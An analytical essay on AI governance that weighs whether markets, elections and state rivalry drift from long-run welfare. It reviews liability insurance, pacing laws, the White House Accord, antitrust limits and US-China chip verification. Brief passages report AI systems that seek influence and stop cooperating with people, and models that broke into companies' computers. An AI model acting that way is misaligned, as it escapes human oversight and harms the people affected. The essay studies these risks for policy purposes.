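The Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked, and successes are overrepresented among the famous treaties people look to for lessons. It also had nearly every advantage in the table, so we can't tell from it which ones an AI agreement could do without.

The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence that arms control treaties worked than it seems. The world came close to nuclear war several times, and if one of those crises had led to war, few people would be left to study how well the treaties worked.

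A less famous failure, the 1946 attempt to control atomic weapons, may be closer to the case of AI than any of the successes. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority with the power to inspect. It offered to give up its bombs once inspections were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Negotiators who ask China to accept inspections while the United States keeps its lead in AI would face the same disagreement about who has to act first.

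## Do elections, markets and states aim at something other than long-run welfare?

A treaty limits one dangerous activity at a time. Some writers think the trouble goes deeper, because the people who win elections, run profitable companies and lead powerful states got there by being good at winning, which is different from making people's lives go well for generations. Their argument runs as follows:

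1. Candidates succeed by winning votes, companies by making profits, and rival states by being more powerful than one another. None of them succeeds simply by improving human welfare in the long run.
2. Votes, profits and power still go along with welfare under certain conditions. Customers have to be able to judge what they buy, for instance, and governments have to need the people they govern.
3. Powerful AI weakens those conditions.
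4. Outcomes therefore drift away from welfare, although nobody intends it.

This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such dangers systemic risks because they come from how AI fits into a society. The first two steps of the argument are fairly sound, though somewhat exaggerated. The third is plausible, and the fourth follows only if people fail to notice and correct the drift in time.

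### Competition without a plan

Nobody checks the results of competition as a whole the way an engineer who wants a lighter bridge checks that it will stand up. Suppose careful companies have 90 percent of an industry's sales and grow by 5 percent a year, while careless ones save money on safety and grow by 8 percent. After 78 years, the careless companies would have half the sales, even if no manager had become less careful. If AI raised the growth rates to 50 and 80 percent, the same change would take 12 years.

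Bostrom described where this might lead in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. People who spend time on art or play could lose out to beings that do nothing but work. If human minds ran on computers, they might replace their parts one by one with more efficient software, until a rich and technologically advanced civilisation contained no conscious beings. Bostrom presented these as possibilities to guard against, and argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent them.

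Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied the idea to existing institutions in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children. In his account, somebody gains an advantage by giving up something valuable, and everyone else has to give it up too or lose. They all end up in the same relative position as before, without the valuable thing.

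Alexander also argues that life isn't already much worse partly because companies and politicians usually have to please somebody. In his example, an Ethiopian coffee plantation can't let its coffee get too bad, because Americans would stop buying it, and can't pay too little, because its workers would leave. Both protections can fail. The owner might find a pesticide that increases the harvest but makes unsuspecting customers ill, or a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people do.

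Everyday examples therefore support the second premise. Voters seldom reward disaster preparedness, probably because they seldom notice it. A share price can reflect profits expected decades from now and still leave out the harm a company does to others.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. Assuming that they are only 95 percent selfish would do much to change the conclusion. The worked example at the start supports this, since even slight concern for strangers would have justified the delay. But kindness does less good if competition reduces the influence of kind people. In the growth example, even if all the careful managers were generous, their companies would still shrink as a share of the industry unless customers paid a little more for safety.

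How fast this happens depends on how often losers disappear. Restaurants close every week, but foreign conquest has wiped out very few countries since 1945, and a party that loses an election usually fights the next one. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and some have enormous reserves. Anthropic has postponed a training run, and the Trump administration held back two of Anthropic's models without any pressure from voters. Leaders like these still have choices, so it is misleading to describe them as if the system forced them to maximise profit or votes.

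Critics who call "optimise" a metaphor are partly right, because a national budget comes out of bargaining among legislators, lobbyists, courts and officials, and no single quantity reliably rises as a result. The more extreme versions of the argument that institutions optimise leave this out. *The Governance Alignment Problem*, an essay on a personal website, claims that if a country replaced all its politicians, it would have the same mix of them again within two elections. The essay offers no evidence for this. In one of its own examples, 85 percent of Swiss voters approved a constitutional limit on government debt, which suggests that voters can plan ahead.

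It is hard to deny that people who neglect votes or profits for long tend to lose their jobs to people who don't. The first premise requires only this tendency, not an overarching optimiser.

### When a measure stops working

Votes and profits are proxies, countable stand-ins for something people can't count. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

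Suppose a city judges its police by how many crimes people report. The police can lower the number by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. Prevention has diminishing returns, so p units of effort cut reports by 40√p. Discouraging victims cuts reports by 5 per unit of effort, and each report suppressed does half as much harm as preventing a crime does good.

A police chief who cares only about the figure puts each unit of effort wherever it lowers the figure most. One more unit of prevention cuts reports by about 20/√p, which is more than 5 until p reaches 16. After that, all further effort goes into discouraging victims:

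| Total effort | Effort on prevention | Effort on discouraging victims | Fall in reported crime | Benefit to the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 36 | 16 | 20 | 260 | 110 |
| 64 | 16 | 48 | 400 | 40 |
| 100 | 16 | 84 | 580 | −50 |

Up to 16 units of effort, the reported crime figure perfectly tracks what the city gains. Beyond that, reported crime keeps falling while the city becomes worse off, and at 100 units the city is worse off than if the police had made no effort at all. The chief has the same goal throughout, but more resources to pursue it.

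In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that AI could lead a whole society to pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want. It is easy to measure whether an advertisement persuaded somebody, and much harder to measure whether it helped them work out what was true. Trial and error works well for persuasion, and AI lets companies and governments try far more strategies. Christiano expects profit and reported crime to be useful guides to what people want for a while, but to become misleading as companies manipulate their customers and police forces hide their failures.

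People would keep repairing the measures until the system became too complicated for them to understand. They might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer. Christiano also describes a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves stop cooperating once people can no longer recover.

Christiano's argument, as *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarizes it, depends on AI widening the gap between what people can and can't measure. In the police example, the gap could widen or narrow. If AI made it twice as easy to discourage victims, the turning point would fall from 16 units of effort to 4. If instead the city surveyed people about crime and uncovered half of the hidden cases, the turning point would rise to 64.

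Some institutions do make such checks. England and Wales have surveyed crime victims since 1982, and in 2014 inspectors found that the police were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes people reported. Both sides can cite this case, since the distortion was large but people outside the police exposed it. Whether AI makes proxies more dangerous therefore depends on whom it helps more, the people who manipulate them or the people who audit them, and nobody knows yet which it will be.

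### Why governments and companies have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest case for the third premise. It argues that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need them to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have been limited, because a movement that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it.

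AI might eventually do all of this work. A company that insisted on human workers would lose business to one that didn't, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil, whose rulers need less from their people. In the worst case they describe, people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

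They also think some obvious remedies could backfire. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make up for lost wages, but people would then rely on the government for income when it no longer needed them.

Critics answer that people's lives have improved enormously alongside elections, markets and even rivalry between states. Global life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to more than 70. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people have gained, but think this happened because institutions needed them. British school meals offer some support for this view, since Parliament let councils provide them in 1906 partly because so many volunteers for the Boer War had been unfit to serve. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the improvements of the past century are a poor guide to what would happen once armies and employers no longer needed healthy people.

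A better test is how institutions treat people whose work they don't need. Oil states provide mixed evidence. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power, while Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Pensioners are a stronger counterexample. Few of them work or could fight, yet rich countries on average spend more public money on pensions than on education. Pensioners can vote, and younger people expect to grow old. But votes matter only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. Automating the police and the army could therefore remove the protection that voting gives pensioners, while automating offices and factories would not. This makes the third premise more convincing about force than about labour.

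### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson objects that the money companies save on wages has to go to somebody, and unless AI systems own property, it goes to the people who own capital. Suppose an economy of 100 pays 60 in wages and 40 to owners, and AI makes it ten times larger while ending paid work. The owners now receive all 1,000. People as a whole are ten times richer, although most have lost their income, and a 6 percent tax on the owners would replace all the lost wages.

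Davidson concludes that the more likely danger is a few people ending up with nearly all the power. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, he sees little reason for the heads of a few governments and companies to compete so fiercely that they lose control themselves, especially since their own AI could warn them. He guesses that their losing control this way is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi disagrees and treats a gradual loss of human control as the default, even if AI obeys its users.

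Davidson is probably right that owners would do better than everyone else, but he may overestimate their ability to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, two companies that would both rather slow down can still end up racing. The dispute also matters less to most people than it might seem, because someone with no money or influence gains little if a few other humans are still in charge.

Davidson does describe one way everyone might lose. If there were about 20 frontier companies and several competing blocs of countries, people might come to prefer AI that flattered them. Companies would sell it, and their customers would adopt beliefs that excused the results. Customers would get what they chose, but sales would become a steadily worse guide to what was good for them.

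He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a trustworthy AI system might look after their interests better than they do. Kulveit and colleagues tend to treat a loss of influence as a loss of welfare, but a patient under anaesthetic has no influence over the surgeon and may be much better off for the operation. But the analogy is limited, because the patient chose the surgeon and regains control afterwards.

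### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people also form opinions about a new technology, organise and fight over it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Countries also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may cope better with job losses than the United States, and that China's government can control how quickly AI spreads. Matters are therefore unlikely to get steadily worse in every country at once.

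The American votes against data centres in November 2026 fit this view, but they also showed that people can resist a technology without making it safer. The machine-breakers failed even to stop the looms. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but thought that most would be badly aimed and that countries which slowed down would fall behind. In Jedlička's alternative, which is also worrying, the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it.

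Societies can also take decades to correct their mistakes. In 1924 several workers died making the lead additive for petrol, and the next year medical experts warned that it would poison the public. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help. This is persuasive for job losses, which people notice immediately, but less so for an army that is slowly becoming automated, because people might not learn that they can't overrule it until they try.

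### What would count as long-run welfare?

There is no agreed measure of how well a civilisation is doing. Suppose one future has 10 billion people whose lives are worth 80 points each, and another has 40 billion whose lives are worth 30. The second has more total welfare, 1,200 billion points against 800 billion, but the first has much higher average welfare. Anyone who says that markets or elections are drifting away from long-run welfare has to choose between total and average welfare, or some other standard, or avoid cases where the standards give different rankings.

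Kulveit and colleagues avoid the choice by asking how far institutions give people what they want, leaving aside whether those institutions are just. They acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, and that researchers often have no outside reference point for measuring how well a society serves its members. This is a serious problem for their argument about culture, because if AI changed people's wishes and then satisfied them, a society could fully meet their standard while becoming a place that nobody alive today would choose.

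Using today's wishes as a fixed standard would not solve the problem. Many societies once accepted slavery, and judging later centuries by those societies' wishes would have meant counting part of its abolition as drift.

People disagree much less about disasters than about the best use of the next thousand years. Almost every view of welfare counts the death of billions as a terrible loss, and most place some value on being able to discover and undo mistakes. The argument is therefore stronger when it concerns catastrophes.

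### Who speaks for the future?

In 2004, Bostrom proposed worldwide coordination strong enough to control evolution. Alexander hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and could overrule competition. Both remedies would give somebody enough power to end the competition, so the outcome would depend on who held that power. Alexander acknowledged this, citing Stalin as an example of the risk of putting one person in charge.

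In 1931 Stalin told Soviet factory managers that their country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. Over the next two years famine killed millions, largely because of his policies. He had justified the sacrifices by pointing to both the future and foreign rivals.

People not yet born cannot contradict anyone who claims to act for them. As Shulman and Thornley warned, counting enough future people can justify almost any sacrifice today. The job of guarding the future would also attract people who wanted power for other reasons. Even a dictator has rivals, so putting one person in charge would not end the competition.

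### A modest claim and a strong one

A modest version of the argument survives these objections. Elections, markets and rivalry between states are bad at correcting harms that people can't foresee, that fall on outsiders or that nobody can undo. This claim needs no theory of the best possible future, and it can be true even if these institutions are good at much else. It also fits the fact that democracies with a free press have prevented major famines but took decades to get rid of leaded petrol. An AI catastrophe could be hard to foresee, fall mostly on outsiders and be permanent, so it is close to the worst case for all three.

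In the strong version of this concern, people gradually and permanently lose their influence. This is a real possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely. AI would have to replace people in most work and most uses of force, and people would have to react too late.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for this by tracking labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. A falling labour share would fit Davidson's prediction as well as theirs, because he also expects wages to disappear. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether the AI companies' owners could still overrule their systems.

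## Which changes would bring the incentives closer to the risk?

A government could encourage ministers and executives to look further ahead, charge AI companies for the danger they create for others, or limit how fast all the companies may develop AI. Looking further ahead would probably help least, because people who plan decades ahead can still neglect strangers and want to beat a rival. Charging companies works for accidents after which somebody can still pay. A shared limit acts most directly on a race, but it needs a domestic law and eventually an agreement with China.

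### Institutions that look further ahead

John recommended three reforms that governments could make soon. Government research institutes would study long-term problems and could keep records of who supported which policies and how those policies turned out. Officials would assess how each proposed law would affect later generations, much as builders already assess damage to the environment. Randomly chosen citizens, serving short terms and free to question experts, would advise the government on behalf of people not yet born. John and another philosopher, William MacAskill, later proposed dedicating a house of parliament to future generations.

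The records might make prevention more visible, since a voter could look up who funded a levee that prevented a flood. The assessments are easier to evade. A British bill would have required them to cover 25 years, and John points out that a government could time the harm to fall after that period. He would prefer no cut-off, but a forecast of a law's effects in 200 years would be mostly guesswork.

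Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. It studies long-term trends and replies to a report on the future that each government writes. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee had little direct influence on legislation.

Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider people's long-term needs. The law also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review decisions and recommend changes but cannot block anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The government gave cost as one reason, so her influence is hard to measure. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2020 that public bodies were applying the law but still had to do more to change how they worked.

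Public bodies that represent future generations have not lasted as long when they had more power. Israel's Commission for Future Generations, created in 2001, could demand information from ministries and time to comment on bills. Members of parliament came to resent the interference and the expense, and they did not replace the commissioner when his term ended in 2006.

Independent central banks are the main exception. A minister who controls interest rates can cut them before an election, which creates jobs quickly and inflation later, so many countries gave this decision to officials with long terms and a clear goal. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no obvious loss of growth. The link may not be entirely causal, because voters who hate inflation, as many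 Germans did, are also more likely to want an independent bank.

Central banks have two advantages that an AI agency would lack. Statisticians publish inflation every month, so anyone can see when a central bank is failing to control it, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. Investors also defend central banks by charging a government more to borrow as soon as they expect it to interfere with the bank, while future generations have no comparable group to defend them. An AI agency might also become too cautious, since people would blame it for allowing an accident but seldom for delaying a medicine.

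Building these institutions and earning trust in them takes years, while some forecasters expect dangerous AI within one or two. In that time, the institutions would help most by providing information, such as an official risk estimate that ministers could not easily ignore.

### Making companies pay before an accident

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the developer of a frontier model should be strictly liable for any catastrophe it causes, meaning it would pay even if nobody could prove it was careless. Only the developer would be liable, not its suppliers or customers. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require it to buy insurance up to that cap. The rules would also apply to near misses, meaning events that could easily have caused a catastrophe.

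Compulsory insurance matters because liability alone does not deter a company that could never pay the damages. It also corrects for overconfidence. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, but their premiums would be based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own. Developers also pay the premium now, even if the policy covers harm that would appear years later, so an impatient manager still has to take the cost into account.

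Suppose a company worth $20 billion can release a model now or do six more months of safety work, which would cost it $1 billion. The work would cut the chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

| What the company expects to lose or pay | Release now | Release in six months | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' loss, with no insurance | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |
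| Premium that matches the risk | $2 billion | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| Premium that ignores the risk | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | Nothing |

Without insurance, the company would save much less by waiting than it would lose, so it releases the model now. If it has insurance and the premium matches the risk, it waits. If the premium is flat, it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer pays for the accident. The scheme therefore works only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones.

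Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above what the company could afford is an improvement. He thinks raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care. The first argument looks weaker now that Anthropic is worth several times $200 billion, since that cap would reduce what it could owe. The second also looks weaker, because doing less of an activity is a benefit if the activity is dangerous enough.

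### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers had no record of accidents to work from. Under a 1957 law and its later amendments, American reactor owners each buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country pays a share, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of other owners' reactors.

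Insurers employ engineers to inspect nuclear plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry also set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to Trout, when one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and got the chief executive and chief operating officer removed.

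This is encouraging, but American utilities mostly had local monopolies at the time, so a cautious utility did not lose customers to a reckless one, as a cautious AI company does. Insurers could also study how pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape control.

Required insurance can also fall far short of the damage. Japan made nuclear operators liable without limit, but the owner of the Fukushima plant had to insure it for only ¥120 billion. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the 2011 disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, nearly 180 times as much. By then it had taken control of the company to keep it in business.

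In his November essay, Amodei supports a milder form of liability, in which companies pay if they fail to take reasonable care. He thinks it should accompany regulation, and thezvi agrees that liability is not enough by itself. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would rely mainly on existing courts. It would also require large developers to disclose how they manage frontier risks and bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. This approach may be enough for harms that courts can compensate, but lawsuits begin only after the harm has occurred.

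### When nobody would be left to sue

No insurer could pay for human extinction, and no court would exist to order payment. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts should instead award extra damages for smaller accidents that resemble a catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work, because such accidents may be hard to find and juries would have to guess how closely they were related to extinction. A company might therefore choose to invest in good lawyers rather than in safety.

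Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the danger. To encourage honest answers, the survey would pay people whose answers are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20 percent will call a training run dangerous, and 30 percent do. An answer of "dangerous" then scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and "safe" scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. People who hold an unusual view tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so if most others are honest, each person can expect to score best by telling the truth.

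Developers would want to understate the danger to lower their own fees, so the government could ignore a company's answer when setting that company's fee. Companies might then be tempted to exaggerate the danger to raise a competitor's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The money would go back into safety research. A company that pays for such research helps its competitors too, so the government would add more to projects that several companies support. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that receives $1 million from each of four companies would end up with $16 million, while one that receives $4 million from a single company would get no addition.

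A fee that reflected the full danger would often amount to a ban. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. A company would owe $33 billion for a training run with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing that loss, and $33 trillion, more than a year of US GDP, if the chance were 1 percent. Legislators would have to choose a much lower fee. A company could still reduce what it owed by persuading independent experts that its next model was safer, which is a better incentive than it has now.

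### A speed limit for every company

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
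- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in large banks.
- A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helped to build the next frontier model. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators would block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

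Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). AI that helps build better AI could speed up the development of each generation of models, and the wait would give people time to study one generation before it worked on the next. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The company could still sell the new model during the wait, so the rule would affect customers less than a delayed release would.

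If model generations came six months apart, a 90-day wait after each would stretch an 18-month period to 27 months at most. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models. In Gan's main case, stretching the period to about 28 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, which would be a large improvement but would still leave a frightening risk.

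A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. The rule about capability levels would prevent this if the agency measured progress from a fixed point. That rule would also come closest to pacing as Fudenberg and Koh model it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would end the race if it held, but somebody would still have to decide which systems people can control, so the measurement problem would remain.

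### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

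The companies later agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will set up its controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

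The Accord includes no penalties and says only that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as a success.

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up. Better safety work could make the race faster. In his main case, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies would respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the chance back up to 66 percent. Across the cases he tried,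 faster racing undid between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

Gan is probably right about the direction, but his result follows almost directly from his assumption that the Accord leaves speed entirely to the companies. The companies have also promised to fix any problems the auditors find, and a two-month fix could delay a model by two months. How often that happens will depend on how demanding the auditors are.

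Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The Accord has no similar system for AI evaluators. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

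### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement among companies to slow AI development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrict trade together unreasonably, and courts treat an agreement simply to produce less as illegal whatever its motive. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an agreement to slow AI development could fall into that category. An agreement to do safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be easier to defend but would do less to slow development.

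Four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business six days after Amodei's September essay. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed in public to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for rules.

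Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law allows competitors to make agreements to prevent a catastrophe. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks such agreements help competition and are therefore legal. But the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Competitors that start meeting to discuss safety may do something similar.

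Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

The legal obstacle does the most harm when credible promises would be enough, as in an assurance game, because companies cannot safely exchange them. It does less harm in Gan's model, where each company would break a voluntary pledge anyway. A law avoids both problems because companies can ask for it and obey it without making an agreement among themselves.

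### Slowing down together with China

A law that binds American companies does not restrict Chinese ones, and an agreement between the two governments would need a way to check how each used its computers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described a system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would later compare a sample of the snapshots with the owner's records, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could hide a large number of them.

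The inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of the 10,000. The method fails if the secret run uses unregistered chips, and it misses small experiments.

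Governments can reduce the harm from cheating by starting with a small slowdown. A country that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead equal to the time it takes others to notice, multiplied by the fraction by which everyone had agreed to slow down:

| Agreed slowdown | Lead gained if others notice after two months | Lead gained if others notice after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 days | 18 days |
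| 25% | 15 days | 45 days |
| 50% | 1 month | 3 months |

If the American lead is only two or three months, the United States could lose all of it under an agreement to develop AI at half speed with slow inspections. A 10 percent slowdown would risk much less of the lead, and the two countries could slow down further as they got better at checking compliance.

The United States or China could begin with a conditional promise. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and a treaty followed within two months. Congress could pass limits on AI that would take effect when China adopted matching ones and lapse if inspectors found cheating. Neither country would then have to slow down alone, although someone would have to judge whether the limits matched.

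The agreements so far are much looser. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in November that a human should always be involved in major military operations that use AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect the competition between the two countries. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

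### The dangers of stronger rules

Amodei would exempt smaller companies from his law, which partly answers the suspicion that leading companies want rules to hold back competitors. OpenAI's plan for federal rules deserves more suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that the plan's provisions for overriding state laws were far more complete than those for measuring danger and deciding who would assess it. A law like that could remove existing state rules before anyone had designed the tests meant to replace them.

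Officials may also abuse the power to stop a company. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei wrote pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy. The worry is realistic, because a president could use such a power to punish a company for criticising him. Emergency powers also tend to outlast the crisis that prompted them. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. A law could require officials to publish their reasons for stopping a company, let a court review the order within days and make the order expire unless the agency renewed it with new evidence.

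These protections take time, and government is already slow, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress could save time by writing the 60-day wait into the law, since that requires no new science, unlike defining the capability levels. Europe postponed some of its AI rules partly because the technical standards were not ready.

Some precautions will also prove unnecessary. In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model, fearing that people would use it to spread false news. The model now looks primitive, and The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) cites this as a reason to distrust later warnings. One false alarm is weak evidence about much stronger systems, especially after several of them have broken into real companies' computers. The GPT-2 case is a better argument for rules that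 expire when the evidence changes.

Each remedy acts on a particular cause and can fail in its own way:

| Cause | Remedy | How it changes the incentive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizons | Institutions for future generations, or an independent agency | People who do not face the next election assess or make long-term decisions | Advisers are easy to ignore, and powerful bodies are easy to abolish |
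| Prevention that nobody sees | Published audits, and records of who supported which precautions | Voters and investors can reward care before a disaster | The Accord does not require companies to publish audits |
| Harm to other people | Strict liability with compulsory insurance, or a fee for each training run | Companies pay for danger in advance | Nobody can price the largest risks reliably |
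| Competition between companies | A waiting period and capability levels that bind every frontier company | Slowing down no longer means falling behind | It needs a law, and the leaders may shape it |
| Rivalry between countries | A small joint slowdown that grows as inspections improve | Each country slows only if the other does | Hidden chips and better algorithms are hard to detect |
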